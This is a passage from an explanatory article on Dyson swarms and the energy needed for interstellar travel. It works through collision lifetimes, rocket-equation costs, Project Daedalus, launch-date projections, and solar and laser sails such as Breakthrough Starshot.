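The swarm's effect on the Earth also depends on its distance from the Sun. A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would leave the planet's sunlight unblocked but add infrared light from the swarm's inner surface. Peters calculates that the partial swarm would warm the Earth by less than 3 K, while Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports warming of 140 K for a large complete sphere. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would leave the Earth receiving about as much energy as now,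 but nearly all of it as infrared light. Plants could not live on infrared light, so the Mercury plan would have to leave gaps for sunlight to reach the Earth.

### Collisions and upkeep

The largest running problem would be traffic. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so any two circular orbits of the same size cross at two points unless they lie in the same plane. To catch light going in all directions, a swarm needs orbits at every tilt. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how long a swarm would last if nobody steered it and its orbits became random:

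collision time ≈ orbital period ÷ (2π × fraction of the sky covered)

For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance, this is 0.16 years, or about two months. The swarm could break up much sooner, because collectors would collide at tens of kilometres per second and each collision would produce many fragments that could each destroy another collector. Lacki estimates that this chain reaction would break up the swarm in about 0.0063 years, a little over two days.

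A partial swarm would last longer. By the same formula, the collision time would be about two years for Peters's swarm and 16 years for one that covered 1 per cent of the sky at the Earth's distance. *Dust to Dust* (2026) gives about a million years for a very sparse set of planet-sized objects at the same distance. Other civilisations might use such a set as a signal.

Builders could put collectors in belts that never cross, at slightly different distances from the Sun, instead of in random orbits. Lacki considers how many such belts would fit. But the planets' gravity and the pressure of sunlight would gradually shift the orbits until some of them crossed, so the swarm would need active steering for as long as it existed. Armstrong and Sandberg regard this as a minor difficulty, because each collector would have plenty of energy for small corrections. Lacki's result is consistent with their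 view because it applies to swarms whose guidance has failed, but it means that a dense swarm could not survive a long breakdown in control.

Collectors that did not orbit would avoid high-speed collisions. A light enough reflector could hover, because sunlight would push it outwards as strongly as gravity pulled it in. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, gives the maximum mass per unit area for this at the Sun as 1.53 grams per square metre, equivalent to aluminium foil about half a micrometre thick. A full sphere of such reflectors at Mercury's distance would have a mass of about 6.4 × 10^19 kilograms, one five-thousandth of the planet's mass and about 7 per cent of Ceres's.

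These reflectors would not stay in position. Far from the Sun, gravity and light pressure both weaken with the square of the distance, so if they balanced at one distance they would balance at all of them, and a reflector given a small push would keep drifting. Close to the Sun, the Sun's large apparent size weakens the light pressure slightly, which makes the balance unstable.

McInnes found that a dense cloud of reflectors could correct this without steering. The inner reflectors would block some of the light, so one that drifted outwards would receive less push and fall back, while one that drifted inwards would receive more and rise. Reflectors farther out would receive less light, so they would have to be lighter. The calculation covers only small disturbances and perfect mirrors, which collect no energy. A surface that absorbed the light would receive half the push, so to hover it would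 have to be half as heavy as a mirror of the same area, including its power equipment.

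## How much energy does it take to send a ship to another star?

A one-tonne probe moving at 10 per cent of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what humanity uses in six and a half hours. The Sun radiates that much in about a nanosecond, so a finished swarm could easily supply it. Launching the probe would take more energy than this, because engines waste some of it and a rocket has to push its own fuel.

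Ships have to go very fast because the stars are so far away. After nearly 50 years of flight, Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, is 172 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is (Bailer-Jones 2026, *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*). Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.37 light-years away, and Voyager would take about 77,000 years to travel that far at its present 17 kilometres per second. Getting there in 50 years would require a speed of nearly 9 per cent of the speed of light.

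### Energy and speed

The kinetic energy of a ship of mass m is

E = (γ − 1)mc²

where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) for a ship moving at speed v. At low speeds this is almost the same as the familiar ½mv². The familiar formula is less than 1 per cent too low at a tenth of light speed, but 19 per cent too low at half of it.

For a tonne at 10 per cent of light speed, γ is 1.00504, so:

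0.00504 × 1,000 kilograms × 8.99 × 10^16 = 4.5 × 10^17 joules

4.5 × 10^17 joules ÷ 1.90 × 10^13 watts = 23,800 seconds, or 6.6 hours

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy per kilogram (joules) | Time to Alpha Centauri | Human power use to match one tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 × 10^12 | 437 years | 4 minutes |
| 10% | 4.5 × 10^14 | 44 years | 6.6 hours |
| 20% | 1.9 × 10^15 | 22 years | 27 hours |
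| 50% | 1.4 × 10^16 | 9 years | 8.5 days |

The times leave out speeding up and slowing down. Halving the length of the trip takes a little over four times the energy.

A tonne may be too little for a useful mission. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (Crawford, 2017) argues that a thorough study of another planetary system would probably need about 100 tonnes of instruments, landers and transmitters. At 10 per cent of light speed, that payload would have 4.5 × 10^19 joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as humans use in four weeks.

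### Why carrying fuel multiplies the bill

A rocket moves forward by throwing material backwards. The speed it gains depends on how fast the exhaust leaves and how much of the rocket's starting mass is fuel:

Δv = v_e × ln(M_start / M_end)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, v_e is the exhaust speed, and M_start and M_end are the masses before and after the burn. The mass ratio is M_start divided by M_end. Each time Δv increases by v_e, the mass ratio is multiplied by 2.72, because the rocket must also accelerate the fuel it will burn later.

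Chemical rockets cannot practically reach the speeds needed for interstellar travel. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so a rocket with a fuelled mass 20 times its empty mass, a higher ratio than most real rockets have, would gain 13.5 kilometres per second. To reach 10 per cent of light speed, the ratio would have to be about 10^2,900, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

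The rocket equation also gives the energy required. Even with a perfect engine, a rocket needs more energy than the ship's final kinetic energy, and dividing the energy in the exhaust by that kinetic energy shows how much more.

| Speed gained ÷ exhaust speed | Mass ratio | Exhaust energy ÷ ship's kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.1 |
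| 5 | 148 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 220 |

A rocket uses energy most efficiently when it gains about 1.6 times its exhaust speed. If the exhaust is slower, most of the energy goes into accelerating fuel, and if it is much faster, most of the energy leaves with the exhaust.

Stopping at the destination takes a second burn as large as the first, which doubles Δv and therefore squares the mass ratio. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a probe stopping a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light would need a starting mass of 79 grams with antimatter, 20 kilograms with fusion or 31 tonnes with fission. They assumed that a fixed launcher would do the accelerating, so these figures cover only the braking. Lasers or other beams could also push a ship without onboard fuel, but they would still have to supply its kinetic energy.

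### Energy per kilogram of fuel

Nuclear fuels hold millions of times as much energy per kilogram as chemical fuels, and antimatter holds a few hundred times as much as nuclear fuels. The exhaust speeds in the table are upper limits because they are calculated as if all the energy released went into the exhaust.

| Fuel | Share of mass turned into energy | Energy per kilogram (joules) | Highest exhaust speed (share of light speed) | Fuel holding the energy of 1 kg at 10% of light speed |
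|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 0.00000001% | 10^7 | 0.0015% | 45,000 tonnes |
| Uranium fission | 0.09% | 8.3 × 10^13 | 4.3% | 5.5 kg |
| Deuterium–helium-3 fusion | 0.39% | 3.5 × 10^14 | 8.8% | 1.3 kg |
| Antimatter with ordinary matter | 100% | 9.0 × 10^16 | 100% | 5 grams |

Switching from chemical fuel to fission gives by far the largest increase in energy per kilogram of fuel. *The Search for Technosignatures* puts that increase at almost seven orders of magnitude, and the further increase from fission to fusion at less than one.

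Turning that energy into fast exhaust is harder than releasing it. A reactor that heats hydrogen cannot run much above 3,000 K without melting, which limits its exhaust to about 10 kilometres per second, according to Bailer-Jones. One design would let the fragments of split atoms fly straight out of the engine at 5,170 kilometres per second, but with so little thrust that the trip would take about a thousand years. Project Orion, an American study that began in the 1950s, proposed a ship pushed by a series of nuclear bombs. *Project Icarus* (Long, Obousy and colleagues, 2010) describes a version that would have reached 3 per cent of light speed and arrived at Alpha Centauri in about 140 years.

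An antimatter-powered ship would be far lighter, but the antimatter has to be made first. Crawford estimates that accelerating a 100-tonne payload to a tenth of light speed and then stopping it would use 18 tonnes of antimatter to heat about 7,000 tonnes of other material. Making antimatter currently takes more than 10 million times as much energy as it releases, according to *Maximizing specific energy by breeding deuterium* (2019). At that efficiency, making 18 tonnes would take more than 10^28 joules, or tens of millions of years of human energy supply. Antimatter is therefore a way of storing energy, and only a civilisation that already had stellar amounts of power could use it on this scale.

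### Project Daedalus

Project Daedalus, which volunteers from the British Interplanetary Society produced between 1973 and 1978, is still the most detailed published design for a fusion starship. It is an uncrewed two-stage rocket that would fly past Barnard's Star, 5.9 light-years away, after about 50 years. Electron beams would ignite 250 small pellets of deuterium and helium-3 every second, and a magnetic field would direct the hot debris backwards as exhaust.

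| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 46,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
| Structure | 1,690 tonnes | 980 tonnes, including 450 of payload |
| Burn time | 2.05 years | 1.76 years |

The whole vehicle has a mass of about 52,700 tonnes. Long and colleagues give the exhaust speed as around 10,000 kilometres per second for both stages, so the rocket equation gives:

First stage: 10,000 × ln(52,670 / 6,670) = 20,700 kilometres per second

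Second stage: 10,000 × ln(4,980 / 980) = 16,300 kilometres per second

The stages together reach 37,000 kilometres per second, or 12.3 per cent of light speed. Dropping the first stage helps a great deal because the second stage does not have to push the empty tanks.

Each first-stage pellet weighs about three grams and releases 170 billion joules, according to Bailer-Jones. At 250 pellets a second, the engine would produce 42 terawatts, more than twice the power humanity uses. Burning all the first-stage fuel would release about 2.6 × 10^21 joules. The second stage would add roughly 0.2 × 10^21 joules if its smaller pellets gave as much energy per gram. Together, the two stages would release about 2.8 × 10^21 joules, nearly five years of human energy supply.

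The payload would end up with 3.1 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, a ninth of the total. The rest would go into the exhaust, the engines and the empty structure. This is still a good result for a rocket, and it depends on burning only about a sixth of the fuel and using the unburned part as extra exhaust.

Such an engine is a long way off. The best laser fusion experiments, at the National Ignition Facility in California, have released about one ten-thousandth of the energy per pellet that Daedalus needs, and the facility fires one or two pellets a day. Daedalus would also need 30,000 tons of helium-3, according to Centauri Dreams. Helium-3 barely exists on Earth, so the designers planned to mine it from Jupiter's atmosphere.

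As designed, Daedalus could not stop at its destination. Crawford notes that its second stage could serve as a brake, but this would halve the top speed and double the travel time. Stopping from full speed would take a braking rocket as large as Daedalus, and accelerating that rocket to full speed would take another one 54 times as heavy. The combined vehicle would have a mass of nearly three million tonnes and release about 250 years' worth of humanity's energy supply.

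### When could humanity afford a launch?

In *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011), Marc Millis, a former NASA propulsion researcher, estimated when the first interstellar missions could launch, based on energy alone. He projected world energy production forward from its 2007 level at 1.89 per cent a year, the average growth rate since 1980. He used the Space Shuttle to estimate what share of that energy a society might devote to a major space project. The Shuttle's share of American energy use peaked in 1985, when launches used 1.3 millionths of the total. Millis assumed that the world would give an interstellar mission the same share of one year's energy.

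He considered two missions. One is a 25,000-tonne colony ship for 500 people that leaves the solar system at 42 kilometres per second with no destination. The other is a ten-tonne probe that reaches Alpha Centauri in 71 years and stops there. For each, he calculated the kinetic energy alone and the energy needed by a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 per cent of light speed.

Using the Energy Institute's figures for 2025, when growth was slightly slower, makes every date later. The table also gives results for larger shares. Fuel for the 2,000 launches a year needed to maintain Starmind would equal about 0.017 per cent of world energy supply, some 130 times the Shuttle's share.

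| Mission | Energy (joules) | Millis's date | 2025 data, Shuttle's share | 2025 data, 0.017% | 2025 data, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colony ship, kinetic energy only | 2.3 × 10^16 | 2196 | 2230 | now | now |
| Probe, kinetic energy only | 3.3 × 10^18 | 2463 | 2520 | 2230 | now |
| Colony ship, rocket | 4.8 × 10^18 | 2482 | 2540 | 2250 | now |
| Probe, rocket | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2566 | 2640 | 2350 | 2100 |

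Every tenfold increase in the share of energy used for spaceflight brings the launch forward by about 137 years. The choice of share therefore matters more than anything about the ships, and one busy year of the Shuttle programme is weak evidence for what people centuries from now would use. On Millis's formula, saving up energy for ten years also brings the launch forward by more than a century, although he thought that spreading the energy over several years would move the dates by only a few years.

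Millis's range for the lowest-energy mission, 2106 to 4220, is so wide because he used the year-to-year variation in growth as the uncertainty in its long-run average. If growth varies independently from year to year, the uncertainty in the 27-year average is only about one-fifth as large, and the range shrinks to roughly 2170 to 2240.

The colony ship would also need only about a sixth of the energy he calculated. The Earth already moves around the Sun at 30 kilometres per second, so a ship launched in the same direction would need to gain only about 17 kilometres per second, including what it needs to escape the Earth. The rocket version wastes energy because its exhaust is far too fast for such a slow ship. Exhaust at about 26 kilometres per second would cut its energy more than a hundredfold and bring the date forward from 2540 to about 2250, although the ship would need 100,000 tonnes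 of propellant.

If launching the probe by rocket took the same share of humanity's energy as the Shuttle did, humanity would have to use 5.6 × 10^17 watts, more than three times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Waste heat would rule that out on the planet's surface. The mission would therefore need either a larger share of the world's energy or energy from industry in space, and Crawford expects the latter.

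### When it pays to wait

A crew that leaves early may find on arrival that a later, faster ship has overtaken it. Millis calls this incessant obsolescence. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls it an incentive trap, because everyone might keep waiting for a faster ship, and shows that waiting eventually stops being worthwhile.

If ships become faster at a steady rate, the total time until arrival is the wait plus the trip:

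T = t + τ₀ / 2^(t/h)

Here t is the wait, τ₀ is the length of the trip if the ship left today, and h is the time it takes ship speeds to double. In Kennedy's example, described in Centauri Dreams, a trip to Barnard's Star would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, and speeds double every century.

| Wait (years) | Trip (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
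| 500 | 375 | 875 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 690 | 100 | 790 |
| 900 | 23 | 923 |

Waiting another year gets a ship there sooner as long as it shortens the trip by more than a year. The cut in trip time shrinks as the trip gets shorter, and it falls to one year when the trip takes h / ln 2, or 1.44 doubling times. A ship that leaves then arrives before any that leaves earlier or later. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) gives Kennedy's answer as a wait of about 635 years and a trip of 145, with the economy growing 1.4 per cent a year. That agrees with the table if speed grows about half as fast as the economy, as it would if energy limited speed.

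How short a trip must be before it makes sense to leave at once, rather than wait for a faster ship, depends on how quickly speeds improve and not on the destination. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculated this rate from the steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre per second, to Voyager 1 in 2015. Speeds grew by an average of 4.72 per cent a year, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, waiting no longer brings an earlier arrival once a trip takes less than about 22 years. To reach Alpha Centauri in that time, a ship would have to travel at 19.6 per cent of light speed.

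Heller's growth rate looks too high for this purpose. Nothing launched since Voyager 1 in 1977 has left the solar system faster, although at Heller's rate speeds should have doubled three times by now. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue. If the energy available for a launch grew at 1.7 per cent a year instead, speed would grow by about 0.85 per cent a year, because energy rises with the square of speed. The best time to leave would then be when the trip took about 120 years, which for Alpha Centauri means travelling at a little under 4 per cent of light speed.

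The calculation assumes that progress continues while people wait. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that if nobody buys slow computers, nobody develops fast ones, and the same may be true of starships. Kennedy answered that anyone competing to settle a particular world can still work out the best time to leave, whatever the growth rate. Millis observes that the problem does not arise for people who do not care about arriving first, such as those who want to ensure that humanity survives a disaster on Earth.

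### What the energy figure leaves out

A ship could slow down without using fuel by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas between the stars. Bailer-Jones estimates that the equipment would measure tens or hundreds of kilometres and have a mass of tonnes or more, which suits a large ship but not a small probe. Crawford says that braking this way would probably lengthen the trip by many decades.

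Dust is a smaller problem than it sounds, at least for large ships. At a tenth of light speed, a grain a tenth of a millimetre across would hit with about 600,000 joules of energy, as much as a one-kilogram object moving at over a kilometre per second. Crawford calculates that ordinary dust would wear away about five kilograms of shielding per square metre on the way to Barnard's Star. Nobody knows how common the larger grains are. The Daedalus team proposed sending a cloud of fine particles ahead of the ship to destroy them.

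People on board need energy too, and on a slow ship they would use more than the engines. Millis allows 11 kilowatts per person, the American average in 2007. At that rate, 500 people would use as much energy in a century as the kinetic energy of his colony ship. Faster travel takes more energy at launch but shortens the time during which the passengers need power. With his figures of 50 tonnes and 11 kilowatts per person, a ship with perfect engines that stopped at Alpha Centauri would use the least energy at about 170 kilometres per second. The trip would take about 8,000 years and use 2 × 10^18 joules, equal to 30 hours of human power use in 2025. Keeping 500 people and their machines going for 8,000 years would be much harder than finding the energy.

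The energy needed after arrival may be even larger. Kennedy (2024), in *The Destination Energy Debt of Interstellar Voyages*, argues that settlers take on an "energy debt" because they must build an economy at the destination that can support them and eventually launch its own ships. A star system without enough material to do this would be a poor choice, even if a ship could reach it with little energy.

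Cost is the most immediate obstacle. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to match the kinetic energy of one tonne at 10 per cent of light speed would cost about $10 billion, or $1 trillion for Crawford's 100-tonne payload. These figures exclude energy losses and the ship itself. Crawford concludes that such missions will probably have to wait for an economy in space that can use the solar system's materials and sunlight.

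## Can sunlight or lasers replace the fuel?

Light pushes on whatever it hits, so a ship with a large, thin mirror can speed up without carrying any fuel. Sunlight could drive sails with very little mass out of the solar system, but they would take thousands of years to reach another star. Lasers could get a tiny probe to Alpha Centauri in about two decades. The best-known plan, Breakthrough Starshot, would need a beam of 100 to 200 gigawatts, or roughly 0.5 to 1 per cent of the power humanity uses.

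### How hard sunlight pushes

Light with energy E carries momentum E/c. A black surface that absorbs the light takes up this momentum. A mirror that sends the light straight back takes up twice as much, because it reverses the light's motion. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, 1,361 joules of sunlight reach each square metre every second, so the force on a perfect mirror facing the Sun is

2 × 1,361 / (3.00 × 10^8) = 9.1 × 10^-6 newtons per square metre

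or about nine micronewtons. The push on a whole square kilometre of mirror would be a little less than the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

The Sun's gravity pulls the other way. At the Earth's distance it accelerates everything by 0.0059 metres per second each second. The two forces balance if each square metre of the mirror has a mass of

9.08 × 10^-6 newtons / 0.00593 metres per second squared = 0.00153 kilograms

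McInnes's limit for a hovering reflector is 1.53 grams per square metre. The limit equals L / (2πGMc), where L is the Sun's luminosity, M its mass, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. It is the same at any distance from the Sun, because distance cancels out. Dividing this limit by a sail's mass per square metre gives the sail's lightness number, which is the ratio of the light's push to the Sun's pull.

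### Collectors that hover

Engineers call a mirror that hovers in this way, with a lightness number of 1, a statite. According to *Interstellar Objects From Broken Dyson Spheres* (2023), the American physicist Robert Forward proposed in 1991 that a civilisation could surround its star with separate statites. *Rendezvous Mission for Interstellar Objects Using a Solar Sail-based Statite Concept* (2020) describes a smaller use, in which a few statites would wait near the Sun until astronomers spotted an object from another star system.

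*Stellar Gravitational Lens Engineering for Interstellar Communication and Artifact SETI* (2021) points out that gold leaf a tenth of a micrometre thick is too heavy, at 1.9 grams per square metre. Aluminium is more promising. McInnes notes that a film 15 nanometres thick still reflects light. Such a film would weigh 0.04 grams per square metre, leaving nearly 1.5 grams for everything else.

A hovering power station would be much harder to build than a hovering mirror. Because it would have to absorb the light, the whole station could weigh only 0.77 grams per square metre. If it turned a third of the sunlight at Mercury's distance into useful power, it would supply about four million watts per kilogram. That is 40,000 times as much as 100 watts per kilogram, an optimistic figure for a satellite full of computers.

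Collectors could also use light to carry only part of their weight, and so orbit more slowly than a planet at the same distance. Lacki shows that this does little to prevent damaging collisions, because light that carried half the weight would reduce the orbital speed by only 29 per cent.

### Sails that have flown

Several solar sails have worked in space, but all were far too heavy to hover. Japan's space agency opened IKAROS on the way to Venus in 2010. The Planetary Society, an American non-profit, used sunlight to raise part of LightSail 2's Earth orbit in 2019. NASA opened its ACS3 sail in 2024 to test lightweight composite booms.

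| Sail | Area | Mass of whole craft | Mass per square metre | Light's push as a share of the Sun's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKAROS | 196 m² | about 310 kg | 1,600 g | 0.1% |
| LightSail 2 | 32 m² | about 5 kg | 160 g | 1% |
| ACS3 | 80 m² | about 16 kg | 200 g | 0.8% |

Sunlight pushed on IKAROS with a force of about 1.1 millinewtons, the weight of a tenth of a gram. Even so small a thrust can be useful because a sail never runs out of fuel. If a craft as light as LightSail 2 faced the Sun for a year at the Earth's distance, the push would add up to a velocity change of 1.8 kilometres per second.

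Controllers steer a flat sail by tilting it, which also reduces the light it catches. *Ultra-Thin "Rainbow" Sails Could Power Spacecraft and Shade the Earth* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a sail from the Rochester Institute of Technology that would instead steer sideways using a technology better known from flat-screen displays.

### How fast sunlight could drive a sail

The best way to gain speed from sunlight is to start close to the Sun. Suppose a craft falls inwards from far away with its sail folded, then opens it at its closest point, facing the Sun. The fall gives the craft just enough speed to climb back out, so all the kinetic energy it has left at the end comes from the light:

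½v² = βGM / r

Here v is the final speed, β the lightness number and r the closest distance to the Sun. With r measured in units of the Earth's distance, this becomes

v = 42.1 kilometres per second × √(β / r)

The sail gets half of this energy by the time it reaches twice its starting distance from the Sun, and nine-tenths by ten times that distance. A wider sail catches more light but weighs more in the same proportion, so it goes no faster unless the payload is a large part of the total mass. The Sun's vast output therefore does not help much, and only a lighter sail or a closer pass would make the craft much faster.

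Heat limits how close a sail can get to the Sun. According to *A Fast Response Mission to Rendezvous with an Interstellar Object* (2021), aluminium-coated plastic film could survive at 0.15 times the Earth's distance, where sunlight is 44 times as strong as at the Earth, if it radiated heat well enough. The mission's planners chose 0.2 to be safe, and judged that manufacturers could already make a film 2.5 micrometres thick.

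| Sail | Lightness number | Closest distance (Earth = 1) | Final speed | Time to Alpha Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole craft as heavy as LightSail 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 9 km/s | 140,000 years |
| Plastic film, 2.5 micrometres, no payload | 0.43 | 0.15 | 71 km/s | 18,000 years |
| Aerographite sail | about 7 | 0.6 | 148 km/s | 8,900 years |
| Aluminium film, 15 nanometres, no payload | 38 | 0.15 | 670 km/s | 2,000 years |

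The first craft would leave the solar system more slowly than Voyager 1. The table's speed for the sail made of aerographite, a very light foam of hollow carbon tubes, comes from *Ultrafast transfer of low-mass payloads to Mars and beyond* (2023). The same sail would reach 109 kilometres per second without first moving closer to the Sun. *Low-cost precursor of an interstellar mission* (2020) describes an earlier design, a hollow aerographite ball one metre in radius that would carry a one-gram payload at 51 kilometres per second, three times Voyager's speed.

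The aluminium film is the most speculative case. It probably could not radiate enough heat on its own at that distance. McInnes suggests covering the back with tiny pillars that radiate infrared light, but these would add mass.

No known material would let sunlight push a sail to 20 per cent of light speed. Even a sail opened at a twentieth of the Earth's distance from the Sun would have to weigh no more than about 0.015 milligrams per square metre. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, weighs fifty times as much and reflects almost no light. *The Path to Interstellar Flight* (2020) likewise concludes that solar sails cannot reach such speeds but laser-driven sails can.

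### What a laser changes

A laser beam can be far more intense than sunlight at the Sun's surface, about 63 million watts per square metre, which is the limit for sunlight focused with mirrors and lenses. A laser can also keep nearly all its light on the sail over a long distance.

A gigawatt of laser light pushes on a perfect mirror with

2 × 10^9 / (3.00 × 10^8) = 6.7 newtons

which is about the weight of 680 grams. The force is small because light carries very little momentum for its energy. To give a ship of mass m a speed v, the beam must supply momentum mv, which takes light with energy mvc/2. The ship's kinetic energy is ½mv², so the share of the light's energy that becomes motion is simply v/c.

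That share is 0.006 per cent at Voyager's 17 kilometres per second, 1 per cent at 1 per cent of light speed, and about 18 per cent at 20 per cent of light speed, once relativity is included. The reflected light carries away the rest. Some engineers have suggested bouncing the light many times between the sail and a second mirror, but James Benford, who led Starshot's sail team for several years, says that he and the physicist Geoffrey Landis separately concluded that three or four bounces would be the limit.

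The size of the lens or laser array sets how far the beam can push. Light spreads as it travels, and even a perfect lens cannot focus it to a point. The bright spot in the beam has a diameter of about

2.44 × wavelength × distance / lens diameter

Once the laser spot is wider than the sail, some of the light misses it. Doubling the width of either the lens or the sail doubles the distance at which this happens. For infrared light with a wavelength of about one micrometre, a 2.7-kilometre array could keep its spot within a 4.1-metre sail for about four million kilometres, eleven times the distance to the Moon. A 1,000-kilometre lens and a 3.6-kilometre sail would extend the range to about 0.16 light-years.

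### Forward's designs

In 1984 Forward, then at Hughes Research Laboratories, published three designs in which a laser in the solar system would shine through a lens 1,000 kilometres across. The lens would be made of thin plastic rings and would float far from the Sun.

The simplest design is a flyby. According to LunarSail's *Using Laser-Pushed Lightsails For Interstellar Travel*, a 65-gigawatt laser would accelerate a one-tonne sail 3.6 kilometres wide to 11 per cent of light speed, and the sail would pass Alpha Centauri after 40 years. The laser would run for three years and emit about 6 × 10^18 joules of light, equal to almost four days of human power use.

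Another of Forward's craft would stop at the star. It would have a 71-tonne inner sail, 30 kilometres wide, inside a ring-shaped sail 100 kilometres wide. A 7.2-terawatt laser would push both sails for about 40 years, until they reached 21 per cent of light speed. Near the star, the inner sail would separate and turn round. A 26-terawatt beam would then hit the ring, which would reflect the light back onto the inner sail and slow it to a halt while the ring flew on past the star.

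Forward's largest design would carry people to Epsilon Eridani, 10.8 light-years away, and bring them back. Its sail would be 1,000 kilometres across, with a mass of nearly 80,000 tonnes, and would reach half the speed of light. The laser power would rise from about 43,000 to 75,000 terawatts to make up for the energy the light loses as the sail moves away.

The lens may be the weakest part of these plans. *Fine-Tuning the Interstellar Lightsail* (Gilster, 2005) describes a later analysis which found that such a lens would be inefficient and probably hard to steer. The analysis favoured large mirrors.

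A shorter push needs much more power. Landis (1995), in *Small Laser-propelled Interstellar Probe*, cites a calculation that Forward's type of laser would need a supply of 65 terawatts for 900 hours to send a one-tonne probe past a star at 30 per cent of light speed. At $2 a watt, the power stations alone would cost $130 trillion.

### Breakthrough Starshot

Starshot avoids a huge lens by making the ship very small. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. It aimed to send probes weighing a few grams past Alpha Centauri at 20 per cent of light speed. *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026) describes a version in which 100 million small lasers on the ground would form a single beam of about 100 gigawatts and push a sail five metres wide for ten minutes.

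Glass-like sail materials make this possible. Forward's 1984 sails were metal, which absorbs some of the light and softens if the beam is stronger than about 10,000 watts per square metre. According to Parkin (2018), *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model*, glass-like materials absorb less than a hundred-thousandth as much light as metal, so sails made from them can survive a far stronger beam and accelerate much faster. The sail also does not need to reflect most of the light if it is thin enough. A film 100 nanometres thick that reflects a quarter of the light accelerates 2.5 times as fast as one ten times thicker that reflects nearly all of it.

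Kevin Parkin, Starshot's systems director, used a computer model to find the cheapest array that could do the job. He assumed a one-gram payload, a sail weighing 0.2 grams per square metre and lasers costing one cent per watt. The best design had these features:

- a sail 4.1 metres wide, with a total mass of 3.6 grams including the payload
- an array 2.7 kilometres wide with a peak power of 200 gigawatts, twice the usual figure for Starshot
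- 63 gigawatt-hours of stored energy for each launch, equal to about 12 seconds of human power use
- a construction cost of $8 billion for the array, and $6 million of energy per launch.

The sail would initially accelerate at 14,900 times Earth's gravity. For the first three minutes, the operators would limit the laser power to keep the sail below 625 K. The beam would then begin to spill past the sail, and the operators would increase the power to compensate. After nine minutes, the sail would be 20 million kilometres away and would catch less than a fifth of the light.

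Only 2.9 per cent of the stored energy would end up as motion. The lasers would waste half of it, the atmosphere would block 30 per cent of the beam, and the sail would reflect 70 per cent of the light that hit it. Beam spill and the low momentum of light account for the rest of the loss. Parkin also modelled a test mission at 1 per cent of light speed, which would turn 0.01 per cent of the energy into motion.

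| Design | Mass | Top speed (share of light speed) | Laser power | Multiple of human power use | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkin's test mission | 6.6 mg | 1% | 285 MW | 0.000015 | 7 × 10^-19 |
| Forward's flyby | 1 t | 11% | 65 GW | 0.003 | 1.7 × 10^-16 |
| Starshot, usual description | a few grams | 20% | 100 GW | 0.005 | 2.6 × 10^-16 |
| Starshot, Parkin's model | 3.6 g | 20% | 200 GW | 0.011 | 5 × 10^-16 |
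| Forward's stopping mission, launch | about 780 t | 21% | 7.2 TW | 0.4 | 1.9 × 10^-14 |
| Forward's stopping mission, braking | 71 t | 21% | 26 TW | 1.4 | 7 × 10^-14 |
| Forward's crewed ship, peak | about 80,000 t | 50% | 75,000 TW | 3,900 | 2 × 10^-10 |

These figures are for the light itself. Lasers that were 50 per cent efficient would need twice as much electricity.

Humanity already produces enough power for the small probes. Forward's crewed ship would need almost twelve doublings of today's power use. Generating that much power on Earth would probably produce too much waste heat, so the ship's lasers would have to be in space. They would use only a five-billionth of the Sun's output, and a millionth of that output could power about 5,000 such beams.

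The laser power needed rises steeply with speed. In Parkin's model, accelerating a gram-scale probe to 90 per cent of light speed would take 24 terawatts, 120 times as much as reaching 20 per cent. That is more than all the power humanity uses, although the laser would need it only while the beam was on.

### Where Starshot stands

Starshot has been on hold since 2024. Scientific American's 2025 article *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that most of Milner's $100 million seems never to have arrived. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose work inspired the project, estimated that it spent about $4.5 million on some 30 contracts.

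Benford disputes this account in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026). He says that the project has paused rather than ended, and that its first phase met its goal of looking for problems that would make the idea impossible. He estimates that this phase cost about $25 million, but the two estimates may not cover the same things, since he also counts meetings, staff and advisers. Starshot has not published its final report, and Benford accepts that its solutions still need experiments to confirm them.

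The laser array is furthest from ready. Benford says its size and power are about 100,000 times beyond what engineers can build now. Researchers have combined tens of lasers in the laboratory, according to Scientific American, whereas Starshot would need 100 million. Laser power now costs $100 a watt, the magazine reports. At that price, Parkin's lasers would cost $20 trillion instead of the $2 billion in his model.

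The sail also has to stay in the beam without help from the ground, because it can veer off course in milliseconds and, by the end of the push, a signal would take more than two minutes to reach the sail and return. Benford describes sails whose conical shape or fine surface pattern would push them back towards the centre of the beam. Experimenters have already kept small carbon cones riding on a microwave beam.

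A probe this small could not send back much data. Starshot aimed to return 100 kilobytes, and Benford suggests that slower, heavier probes would do better. He cites a rule that the best mass is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the speed, so a probe travelling half as fast could weigh sixteen times as much.

### Recent sail experiments

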